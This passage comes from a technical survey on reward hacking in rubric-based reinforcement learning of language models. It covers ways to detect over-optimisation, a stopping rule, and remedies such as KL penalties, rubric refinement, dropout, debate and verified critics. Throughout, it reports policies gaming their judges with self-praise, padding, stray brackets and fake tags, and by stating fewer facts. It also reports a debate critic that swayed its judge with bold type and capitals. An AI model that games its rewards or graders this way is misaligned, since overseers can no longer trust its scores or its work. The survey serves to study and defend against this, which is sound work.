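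Some evidence from rubric training suggests that a single count of propensity may also go out of date. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* added a bonus to a judge's score whenever an answer had one chosen feature, such as certain words, self-praise or a fixed layout. A 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally started sooner when the feature had tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps, probably because training reinforced the feature along with the good work. Counting the patterns again at the first few checkpoints would reveal this kind of growth.

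### Why hard prompts are riskier

Under GRPO, the same reward has a larger effect on some prompts than on others. Suppose the judge gives 1 to a share $q$ of the eight answers in a group and 0 to the rest. The mean reward is $q$ and the sample standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$, so an accepted answer has the advantage

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}}=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Suppose the judge gives each of eight answers a reward of 0 or 1, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the standard deviation. An accepted answer's advantage is about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted and about 0.5 if six are accepted. (Some software divides by eight instead of seven when computing the standard deviation, which gives 2.65 in the first case.) A bad answer that gets past the judge is often the only one rewarded on a hard prompt, whereas on an easy prompt it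 is rewarded alongside several correct answers.

Lyu and colleagues compared hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, with easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited a pattern only on the hard problems, and in no pair did it do so only on the easy ones. Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. The two sets came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

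Training can even make a pattern less common on easy problems, because the pattern's average advantage is positive only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the group's answers in general. A pattern with a false-positive rate of 61% becomes more common where the judge accepts 20% of all answers and less common where it accepts 65%. This explains why patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never became common on easy problems. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the difference between hard and easy problems would be smaller but would not disappear, since an accepted answer would still have an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.35 on easy ones.

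A developer should measure exposure separately on the prompts where the starting policy does worst. The formula assumes pass-or-fail rewards, but the same principle applies to graded scores, because an undeserved high score counts for more when the rest of the group scores low.

### Two judges on every checkpoint

During training, the developer saves a checkpoint of the policy at regular intervals. Each checkpoint answers the same set of held-out prompts, and both the training judge and a stronger judge from another developer score the answers, as in Yang and colleagues' runs. If the held-out prompts come from different datasets than the training prompts, the scores also show whether an improvement carries over to new questions.

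In those runs the gold judge cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so most projects can't afford to use it as a reward, but they can still use it as a check. If each training step produces 1,024 answers, the training judge scores 20,480 answers between checkpoints 20 steps apart. Having the gold judge score 300 answers at each checkpoint adds about 30% to the cost of judging, while 1,000 answers would nearly double it.

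The proxy-gold gap is the training judge's average score minus the gold judge's average score on the same answers. The overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that the training judge marks as met and the gold judge marks as not met. The figures that Yang and colleagues give for their medical run at step 600, without any remedy, show how the two are related:

| | Gold judge: met | Gold judge: not met |
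|---|---|---|
| Training judge: met | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| Training judge: not met | 2.5% | 9.8% |

The training judge passed 87.7% of the criteria and the gold judge 48.7%, a gap of 39 points when every criterion counts equally. The overclaim fraction, which is the share of criteria that the training judge passed and the gold judge rejected, is 41.5%. The gap is smaller because the training judge was stricter on another 2.5% of criteria. The false-positive rate is much higher, at 81%, because it counts only the criteria that the gold judge rejected (41.5% divided by 51.3%). The overclaim fraction covers all the credit in an answer, whereas the exploitation rate covers only credit that is new since the last checkpoint.

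A gap of this size at a single checkpoint could simply mean that the gold judge is stricter. Yang and colleagues base their diagnosis on the divergence between the two curves instead, because constant strictness can't make one curve fall while the other rises.

If the training judge's score and the gold judge's score both rise, a widening gap between them is weak evidence of a problem. The gap would grow even in a run with no problems if the gold judge gave half as many points for every improvement. A fall in the gold score is stronger evidence, provided that the gold judge's own errors haven't changed with the policy.

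### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge at all, the self-internalization gap. It compares the policy's normal behaviour with its behaviour when the rubric is in its prompt. For each held-out prompt $x$ with rubric $C$, the policy $\pi_t$ at checkpoint $t$ sees the rubric and writes ten answers. The researchers then compute how probable each answer $y$ is with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

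$$\Delta_t=\text{average of }\ \frac{\log \pi_t(y\mid x)-\log \pi_t(y\mid x,C)}{\text{number of tokens in }y}$$

If a token has a probability of 0.6 with the rubric and 0.3 without it, it contributes $\log 0.3-\log 0.6=-0.69$. The average is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it. With its sign flipped, the measure estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

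In each of the four main runs, $\Delta_t$ correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Any two curves that rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly, so the position of the peak is better evidence. With the weak judge, $\Delta_t$ peaked in mid-training and then levelled off or fell, while with the strong judge it kept rising to the end. $\Delta_t$ always peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint in all four runs, so it didn't help in deciding when to stop.

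The obvious use of $\Delta_t$ is to stop training when it stops rising. For medical policies of three sizes trained against the weak judge, choosing the checkpoint with the highest $\Delta_t$ lost at most 0.13% in panel reward compared with the best checkpoint, while choosing the one with the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81%. These losses are small because the panel reward had mostly levelled off rather than collapsed. A good stopping signal would have helped much more in Yang and colleagues' science run, where the gold score fell by about 22 points.

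The measure could mislead if it rose because answers written with the rubric got worse, or just because answers got longer. Mahmoud and colleagues checked both possibilities. In the medical run, the panel's scores for answers written with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83. (Even the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the trained policy's highest score without it.) As for length, answers grew most in the runs with the weak judge, where $\Delta_t$ stalled.

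The measure treats answers written to satisfy the rubric as the target, so it can't detect a fault in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, $\Delta_t$ kept rising even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model on most prompts. The measure also requires a rubric and access to the policy's probabilities. The evidence for it comes from one family of models, with one random seed per run.

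### Cheap signs and blind reading

Other signs take almost no compute to record at every step. Answer length is the simplest, but it grows in good runs as well as bad ones. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. A count of factual claims adds some information, because answers with more claims usually contain more false ones, but a model has to extract the claims. A developer can also track the share of answers that reach the length limit or that open with the same heading.

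Repeated formats also show up as lower entropy in the policy, meaning that its next token is more predictable. Late in Yang and colleagues' science run, when the answers had turned into templates, average entropy was 0.295, compared with 0.347 in a run that used their remedy. Entropy often falls during ordinary training too, so a low value is mainly a reason to look at the answers.

The gradient norm measures how strongly the reward is pushing the policy's weights to change, and most training software already logs it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on school maths problems against a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The gradient norm rose at about the time the policy began to exploit the judge and the policy's true accuracy collapsed. However,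 they warn that the norm could mislead if the judge gives similarly high scores to a broad range of wrong answers, since training could then settle on those answers with a small gradient.

A language model can also search the logs for changes in the answers. The researchers who planted biases in a judge built an agent that is given only the prompts, rubrics, answers and scores, and compares early answers with late ones. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average over six runs. Monitors that checked one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six. Each run had a single planted bias. All six runs contained hacking, so these figures do not measure false alarms.

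People still need to read the answers. Liu and colleagues discovered what their best policy was doing by reading 100 of its answers, after two judges had approved them. The readers should know the field but not which checkpoint wrote an answer or how the judges scored it. Mixing answers from the starting model and several checkpoints helps hide where each one came from. If one answer in ten uses a new trick, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one that does. It also makes sense to add some of the highest-scoring answers, since training reinforces those most.

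### A stopping rule

It is best to choose a stopping rule before the run, because a rising training reward makes it tempting to continue. One possible rule is to check the gold score every 50 steps while the training judge's score is rising. The developer stops training if the gold score is more than 0.02 below its best value at two checkpoints in a row, or if it is no higher than it was 200 steps earlier, and then goes back to the checkpoint with the best gold score.

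The margin of 0.02 must be larger than the noise. If the change in score between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.17 across prompts, the average over 300 prompts has a standard error of about 0.01. The table applies the rule to invented scores.

| Step | Training judge | Gold judge | Gap | Overclaim fraction | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 9% | 310 |
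| 50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 10% | 340 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 12% | 380 |
| 150 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 15% | 430 |
| 200 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 19% | 500 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 24% | 640 |
| 300 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 30% | 820 |
| 350 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 34% | 980 |

The gap and the overclaim fraction grow from the start, but the gold score also rises until step 200, so stopping on the gap alone would have given up progress. At step 250 the gold score is within the margin. At steps 300 and 350 it is 0.03 and 0.04 below its best, so training stops at step 350 and the developer keeps the checkpoint from step 200. That checkpoint's gold score of 0.51 is probably a little too high, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be raised by luck. Scoring the checkpoint on a fresh set of prompts would give a fairer figure.

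Mahmoud and colleagues published HealthBench scores for every 50 steps of their two medical runs, so we can try the rule on them. With the weak judge, the score fell from 0.293 at step 200 to 0.280 at step 400. That fall is too small to meet the first condition, but the second is met at step 400, so the rule would stop the run there and return to step 200. With the strong judge, neither condition is met by step 450. Two runs can't validate the rule, but they show why it needs a condition for scores that merely stop improving.

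The rule fails if both judges have the same weakness. Suppose that after step 200 the policy in the invented run learns a style that the gold judge also overrates, and the gold scores are 0.54, 0.58 and 0.61 instead of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.47. The gap stays at 0.18 and the gold score keeps reaching new highs, so training continues. Something like this happened with Liu and colleagues' gold judge, which gave rising scores to answers that didn't do the task. A third judge helps only if it doesn't share the weakness, and Zhou's results suggest that judges from different companies often have the same weaknesses. Questions with known answers and blind readers are safer checks, because neither relies on a model to assess the answer.

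Both judges can also apply a bad rubric correctly. Under the rule, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge would have continued to the end, even though the panel without the rubric preferred the starting model's answers. Detecting this problem requires at least one comparison in which neither the judges nor the readers see the rubric.

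## Ways to reduce over-optimisation

Stopping training at the best checkpoint limits over-optimisation, but the policy then keeps only the improvement it made before it began to exploit the judge. Developers can also try to delay or prevent that exploitation by constraining the policy, improving the judge, changing the rubric or training a second model to look for flaws in the answers.

### Restraining the policy

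The oldest remedy is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. Whether it stops an exploit depends partly on how rare the exploit was initially. Suppose one in a million of the starting policy's answers fools the judge. A policy that writes only such answers has a KL divergence of $\log 10^6$, or 13.8 nats, from the starting policy. If the judge gives them 9 and ordinary answers 5, the exploit gains 4 points, so it raises the penalised reward unless $\beta$ is above 4/13.8 = 0.29. At DeepSeek's setting of 0.04, the penalty would be only 0.55 points. A penalty strong enough to stop the exploit would penalise equally rare good answers just as much.

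Gradient regularisation puts no limit on how far the policy moves from its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues instead penalise steepness, measured by how strongly the average proxy reward $J$ responds to small changes in the policy's weights $\phi$:

$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning is that the real quality of an answer usually changes gradually, so a large jump in score after a small change to the answer is probably the judge's error. Steering training towards flatter regions should avoid such errors. The proof assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

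To estimate the extra term, the trainer computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again. Both calculations use the same answers and scores, so the method needs no further judge calls. On eight GH200 processors, the method lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, compared with 7.4 seconds to generate the answers.

Ackermann and colleagues ran the main test with a model judge, using school maths problems. They gave the judge the correct answer for each problem and had it score solutions from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

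| Reward | Restraint | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge | none | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge | KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge | gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Known answers | none | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Known answers | KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Known answers | gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty and gradient regularisation both prevented excessive hacking. The larger policy collapsed without the KL penalty but made a useful gain with it. For the smaller policy, the penalty added 3.5 points, which could be chance, since the standard deviation across three seeds was 3.8 points without it. When known answers were the reward, the same penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by eight points, so it also slowed real learning. Gradient regularisation did better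 than the KL penalty in every column of the results table, but a policy trained against the judge still fell short of one trained on known answers.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that a KL penalty did not prevent policies from severely hacking non-reasoning judges on general requests. Mahmoud and colleagues used a small KL penalty, and their policies still exploited the weak judge.

The kind of task can't fully explain this difference. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a KL penalty raised a 3-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference answers from 44.2% to 52.8%, and gradient regularisation raised it to 59.2%. The reward came from a trained reward model, and GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the preferences used to train that model and the final verdicts. Ackermann and colleagues also searched for the best penalty strength and stopped the runs early. Their result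 shows that a well-chosen penalty can lead to a better checkpoint. Liu and colleagues tested whether hacking set in at all, and a penalty can improve the checkpoint without preventing hacking.

The maths judge was also given the correct answer. The unrestrained policy exploited it with stray brackets and invented formatting tags, which are probably much further from the starting policy's usual output than a correct solution is. A KL penalty works best against such unusual outputs. On a general request, though, a small judge may overrate answers that look ordinary, and a policy can learn to produce those with little KL divergence.

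The training algorithm may also matter. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of responses, which magnifies tiny differences in reward but leaves the KL penalty unchanged, so even a tiny difference can outweigh the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division. None of these experiments was designed to separate the explanations.

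The broad errors that can make gradient-norm monitoring unreliable can also make gradient regularisation ineffective. A rubric judge that accepts a general safety warning in place of a specific one will probably accept many rewordings of it, so the undeserved score may not change sharply with the wording. Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularisation could even encourage hacking in such cases, though they did not observe this.

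### Several judges, or a better one

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses the average or the lowest score as the training reward. Suppose three models give an exploit 9, 5 and 4 and a good answer 7, 7 and 7. The first model alone would reward the exploit more, but the exploit's average of 6 and lowest score of 4 are both below the good answer's 7. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles of reward models help reduce over-optimisation. In the same year, Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, since an ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members make.

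In Zhou's later results on school maths, between 17% and 57% of the trained policy's wrong answers would still have passed if the reward had required all four model judges to agree, depending on how far the judges' mistakes overlapped. That policy had trained on only one judge's verdicts. Training against all four would reward answers that fool them all.

An ensemble of four judges costs about four times as much as a single judge of the same size. An alternative is to use one better judge, which kept the proxy and the panel's scores close together in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, but this can cost much more. According to Yang and colleagues, their training judge, GPT-4o-mini, cost \$0.15 per million tokens read and \$0.60 per million written, while their gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost \$3 and \$15. In a run of 600 steps with 1,024 answers each, where the judge reads 3,000 tokens per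 answer and writes 500, judging would cost about \$460 with GPT-4o-mini and \$10,100 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A developer may be able to use a weaker judge by restraining the policy during training. In the school maths experiments, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained with gradient regularisation against a weaker judge matched one trained without regularisation against a stronger judge. Neither gradient regularisation nor a stronger judge helps with a fault in the rubric.

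### Improving the rubric before training

A rubric often gives two excellent answers the same score, and the tail theory predicts that scoring mistakes among the best answers do the most harm. Zhang and colleagues therefore refine rubrics by comparing excellent answers. GPT-4.1 writes a first version from the prompt alone. In the fullest variant, this rubric scores 16 answers by various strong models, and GPT-4.1 compares the top two and turns the differences into new or sharper criteria. The revised rubric scores the answers again, and the cycle repeats. In one example, about a patient with serious symptoms, the first rubric scored two answers equally. Only one of them said that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, so GPT-4.1 added that as a criterion.

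Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The win rates below are against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The other two columns are scores on benchmarks with expert criteria.

| Rubric refined on | Win rate, health | HealthBench | Win rate, finance | PRBench finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
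| One pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Four varied pairs of excellent answers | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which answers won. Zhang and colleagues chose this design so that a difference in taste between rubric writer and judge could not affect the comparison, but the win rates therefore measure how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences. The gains on the expert benchmarks are in the same direction but smaller. Some of the benefit also comes from access to strong models' answers, because imitating two such answers per prompt, without reinforcement learning, gave a win rate of 25.8% in health.

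In longer runs, the scores of policies trained on the unrefined rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly. With the fully refined rubrics, scores held up much longer, but over-optimisation still appeared late in training. On pairs of strong answers, the refined rubrics' preferences matched GPT-4.1's only 47.9% of the time, compared with 40.3% before refinement, with ties counted as errors.

Two types of refinement relate to faults that Mahmoud and colleagues identified in rubric training. About 7% of the changes split a compound criterion into parts, which should make it harder for an answer to earn full credit by meeting only half of it. Roughly another 7% added penalties, which most rubrics lack. These came more often from comparing good answers than from comparing excellent ones, so a developer who wants the rubric to penalise padding and false claims should probably include some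 weaker answers in the comparisons too.

Strong models' answers show what a rubric should reward, but they may not show how a policy could cheat it. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for ways to cheat by having an attacker model write an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. The judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate model confirms the defect. A repair model then rewrites the rubric, and the new version is kept only if the judge now fails the answer on at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the change. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

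One simple example uses the question "What is the capital of France?" The original rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric catches that error.

The researchers tested how often the rubrics gave the higher score to the better of two answers, using nine sets of labelled pairs. RubricArmor averaged 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for Zhang and colleagues' method and 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. The average was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, so writing out the bad answers and verifying them seems to matter. The rubrics hardly grew, with the average on one benchmark rising from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria.

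The researchers also trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 general prompts. Qwen2.5-3B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for Zhang and colleagues' method and 18.2% for direct rubrics. With the more capable Qwen3-4B, the lead over direct rubrics was only 0.7 points (42.4% against 41.7%). GPT-4.1 judged these comparisons, and *Rubric Armor* calls them indirect evidence about reward hacking. During a long training run, a policy might also find exploits that the attacker missed in seven rounds.

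A round that ends in a repair needs at least six model calls, so a full seven rounds can take more than 40 calls per prompt. Developers make these calls only once, before training. The model that confirms defects can still be mistaken, and its error then becomes part of the rubric.

### Changing the rubric during training

A policy's weaknesses change as it learns, which is a reason to keep revising the reward. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei et al., 2025) derives new criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers. *Rubric Armor* objects that comparison-based methods use whatever answers are available, and these may not exploit the rubric. This objection is weaker if the comparisons include the current policy's answers, which will contain exploits once the policy has learned them.

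Rubric Dropout changes the reward without writing new criteria. At each training step, Yang and colleagues ignore a random share $f$ of each prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three, and compute the reward from the rest. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, because GRPO could not fairly compare answers marked on different criteria. The judge still marks the full rubric in one call, so dropout needs no extra judging.

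The idea is to make it unreliable to depend on a single criterion. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ the answer's mark on it minus the group's average mark. If each criterion survives independently with probability $1-f$, the answer's lead $u$ over its group, before GRPO's division by the standard deviation, has

$$\mathbb{E}[u]=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[u]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

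Suppose one answer leads by 4 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With $f=0.5$, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 points for the first answer and 1 point for the second. The training signal is therefore noisier for the answer that relies on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

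The table gives the gold judge's average score between steps 400 and 600 on prompts from other datasets.

| Policy | Field | No dropout | $f\approx30\%$ | $f\approx50\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

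Dropout mainly reduced the decline after the peak and barely changed the peak itself. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The run without dropout peaked at 67.5, so stopping it there would have given a score about ten points higher than the late average with dropout. Developers can combine dropout with early stopping, but dropout doesn't replace a stopping rule.

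The medical gains are also uncertain. Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting only once, but they did two runs of the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria dropped. The first scored 26.2 and the second 23.1, which is slightly below the run without dropout. The science results are more convincing because all six comparisons favour dropout, some by a wide margin.

For the larger medical policy, dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria raised the score at least slightly, but dropping 60% lowered it by half a point, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. A method that does roughly the opposite, giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most, scored 1.2 points below the ordinary rubric.

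Rubrics often state one requirement several times, which weakens dropout. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the reported comparisons. The largest gain came from repeated runs in the medical setting, but in the earlier pair of runs Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

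MetaRubric, Fan and Yoon's method, changes both how the judge gives credit and what the rubric asks for. For each criterion, the judge separately scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three scores. In the stent example, a zero for missing content would cancel the undeserved credit. The same judge gives all three scores, so it can still make the same mistake in each.

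As a separate check on the medical conversations, a small reader model tries to answer multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's response. Fan and Yoon keep only questions that the reader can't answer without that response. They also pair each training prompt with a copy in which one relevant fact differs, such as the patient's age, so that a standard response can't satisfy the rubrics for both prompts.

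At the end of each training stage, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails, and a language model rewrites vague criteria. A rewritten criterion takes effect only if it improves agreement with a panel of judges on held-out answers and a reviewer confirms that its meaning has not changed. In the Qwen3-4B run, this process revised 45% of the HealthBench criteria.

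| Training method | HealthBench-Hard, 4B | HealthBench-Hard, 8B | PubMedQA, 4B | PubMedQA, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 4.2 | 52.6 | 44.2 |
| GRPO | 10.6 | 7.2 | 72.4 | 70.0 |
| Dr. GRPO | 13.3 | 9.7 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| MetaRubric | 13.0 | 10.3 | 78.4 | 76.8 |

The HealthBench-Hard columns show the benchmark's accuracy score, as marked by GPT-5.5, while PubMedQA has known answers. MetaRubric and Dr. GRPO, the variant that Ackermann and colleagues used, both clearly beat GRPO. Switching from GRPO to Dr. GRPO alone gave between 70% and 100% of MetaRubric's gain in these four columns. The small Gemma model that GRPO had hardly improved on PubMedQA showed the same pattern, scoring 70.8% with Dr. GRPO and 72.0% with MetaRubric.

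It is also unclear which part of the method helps. Removing the evidence checks lowered the 4-billion-parameter policy's score on HealthBench-Hard by 1.2 points, and freezing the criteria and weights lowered it by 3.2, to below that of ordinary GRPO. Yet a policy trained from the start on the final, revised rubric scored only 9.0. Fan and Yoon suggest that the order of the revisions matters because each one responds to the policy's errors at the time. That is possible, but with one seed per setting, differences of this size could also be partly due to chance. The extra scores, reader model and panel also make training more expensive.

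### A second model that argues against the answer

A judge may overlook an error that it would recognise if someone pointed it out. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind, with their team, August 2026) describes a way to have a second model point out errors during reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). One model, Alice, solves a competition maths problem. The second, Bob, criticises the solution. The judge reads the exchange and decides whether Alice is right, and that decision is the reward. After training, the developers keep only Alice and use her first answer, so running the finished model takes no extra computation.

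Bob must argue as strongly as he can against every solution, including correct ones. The researchers compare him to a defence attorney, who must argue the case whatever the truth. They accept that he may make false claims, as long as Alice's answers improve.

A single policy trained directly against the judge hacked it in every set-up tested. The judge's reward kept rising, while true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. With debate, accuracy rose to a higher peak and stayed roughly level. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's verdicts and training on known answers. For instance, if those two peaks were 50% and 70%, debate would reach about 59%. This figure compares only peaks, so it doesn't reflect how well accuracy held up afterwards.

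Bob also learned to sway the judge with more than the specific mistakes he pointed out. He used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that the judge must reject a solution with such a catastrophic flaw. In preliminary runs with no limit on how much he could write to the judge, he learned to exploit its weaknesses and accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore capped his visible output but let him reason privately at any length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think Bob has an advantage because he sees the solution before he attacks it, whereas Alice has to write something that will survive any attack.

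The researchers acknowledge that the cap may also cut off substantial criticism. This would matter more for a research report than for a maths solution, since a short critique can deal with only a few of the report's claims. It is also less clear what the judge should decide about a report, because an opponent can find some flaw in nearly every one. The experiments covered only competition maths, where known answers let the researchers measure accuracy. For other tasks, they propose using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as the measure.

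### A critic that has to be right

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a critic only if an outside check proves it right, rather than for persuading a judge. The critic reads an answer and names one thing that is probably wrong, such as a date in a biography or an input on which a program will fail. A validator then looks up the fact or runs the test. If the error is real, the critic gets 1 and the policy that wrote the answer gets 0; otherwise the rewards are swapped. False accusations therefore earn the critic nothing, however forcefully they are worded.

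One check can stand in for many because an answer is fully correct only if its worst part is correct. If $R(a,c)$ is 1 when answer $a$ passes check $c$ and 0 otherwise, then

$$\prod_c R(a,c)=\min_c R(a,c)$$

A perfect critic would always find the check with the lowest value, so the validator would never need to run the others. Real critics miss errors, so training improves the critic along with the policy.

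Wu and colleagues tested this on short biographies, using a validator that compares claims with Wikipedia. In eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts rose from 65% to 89% with 77,000 checks. Training that checked every fact reached 87% but needed 439,000 checks. Training against a fixed reward model reached 72%. The same validator also measured the final results, so a weakness in the validator would not show up in them.

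A further experiment with Qwen3-4B changed the critic and the validator separately:

| Version | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 62% |
| Critic trained along with the policy | 21.6 | 4.8 | 82% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 83% |
| Validator replaced by random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 61% |

The policy trained against the fixed critic got a slightly higher share of facts right, but partly by stating fewer of them. This resembles reward hacking, since a biography with fewer facts gives the critic fewer claims to challenge. The method depends on the validator, since an active critic did not help when the validator's verdicts were random (last row).

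On programming tasks, the method raised the average benchmark score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 50.8 to 53.2, compared with 52.3 for training with a fixed set of tests. It used about a tenth as many problems as the fixed-test training, and 192,000 test runs instead of 7.9 million.

A validator could check a research report's dates, quoted figures and citations, but not whether its argument is insightful or an important study is missing. The pass-or-fail reward also becomes too strict as answers get longer. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, fewer than 2% of reports with 200 claims will contain no errors, so a good critic would fail almost all of them and the policy would learn little. Scoring each section separately, or having the critic name several errors, might avoid this, but Wu and colleagues did not test answers of that length.

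### Where researchers have tested each remedy

None of these experiments trained a policy to write full research reports, so "long-form" in the table mostly means answers of a few paragraphs.

| Remedy | Tested on long-form answers? | Main problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Yes, with mixed results on general requests | Slows real learning as well as hacking |
| Gradient regularisation | Yes, but only with a trained reward model; with a model judge, only on school maths | May favour errors that survive small changes to an answer |
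| Ensemble | Yes, with scalar reward models | Members share mistakes |
| Stronger judge | Yes, on medical and science questions | High price, and faults in the rubric stay |
| Refinement on excellent answers | Yes, on health, finance and general requests | Delays over-optimisation without preventing it |
| RubricArmor | Yes, on general requests | Only indirect evidence that it reduces hacking |
| Rubric Dropout | Yes, on medical and science questions | Quality still falls after its peak |
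| MetaRubric | Yes, on medical conversations; also on PubMedQA, which has known answers | One seed per setting, and much of the gain also comes from a change of algorithm |
| Debate | No, only on competition maths with known answers | The critic also plays to the judge |
| RLAC | Only on short biographies and programs that an outside validator can check | Needs a reliable validator |

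## Training on short answers that can be checked

Better rubrics, ensembles and debate all rely on a model to judge how good an answer is. A developer can avoid this by changing the task so that the policy ends with a number, name or phrase, and rewarding the policy when that answer matches a known solution. The policy may still run dozens of searches and reason at length before it answers.

### Matching an answer with a known one

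The strictest method takes the final answer from a marked place in the model's output and checks whether it is identical to the reference answer, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Search-R1, a search agent from 2025, was trained with this kind of reward. *SAGE* (2026), which generates questions for such agents, notes that the method needs many questions with reliable answers but no expensive examples of good searches.

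Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. A looser rule measures word overlap with an F1 score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. For example, if the known answer for the dates of the First Punic War is "264 to 241 BCE", the wrong answer "264 to 243 BCE" shares three words with it and scores 6/8 = 0.75, while the correct answer "from 264 BC until 241 BC" shares only two and scores 4/10 = 0.4. When filtering short answers for fine-tuning, *DR Tulu* kept an answer if it scored above 0.9, which neither of these does, or if a language model judged it equivalent to the known answer.

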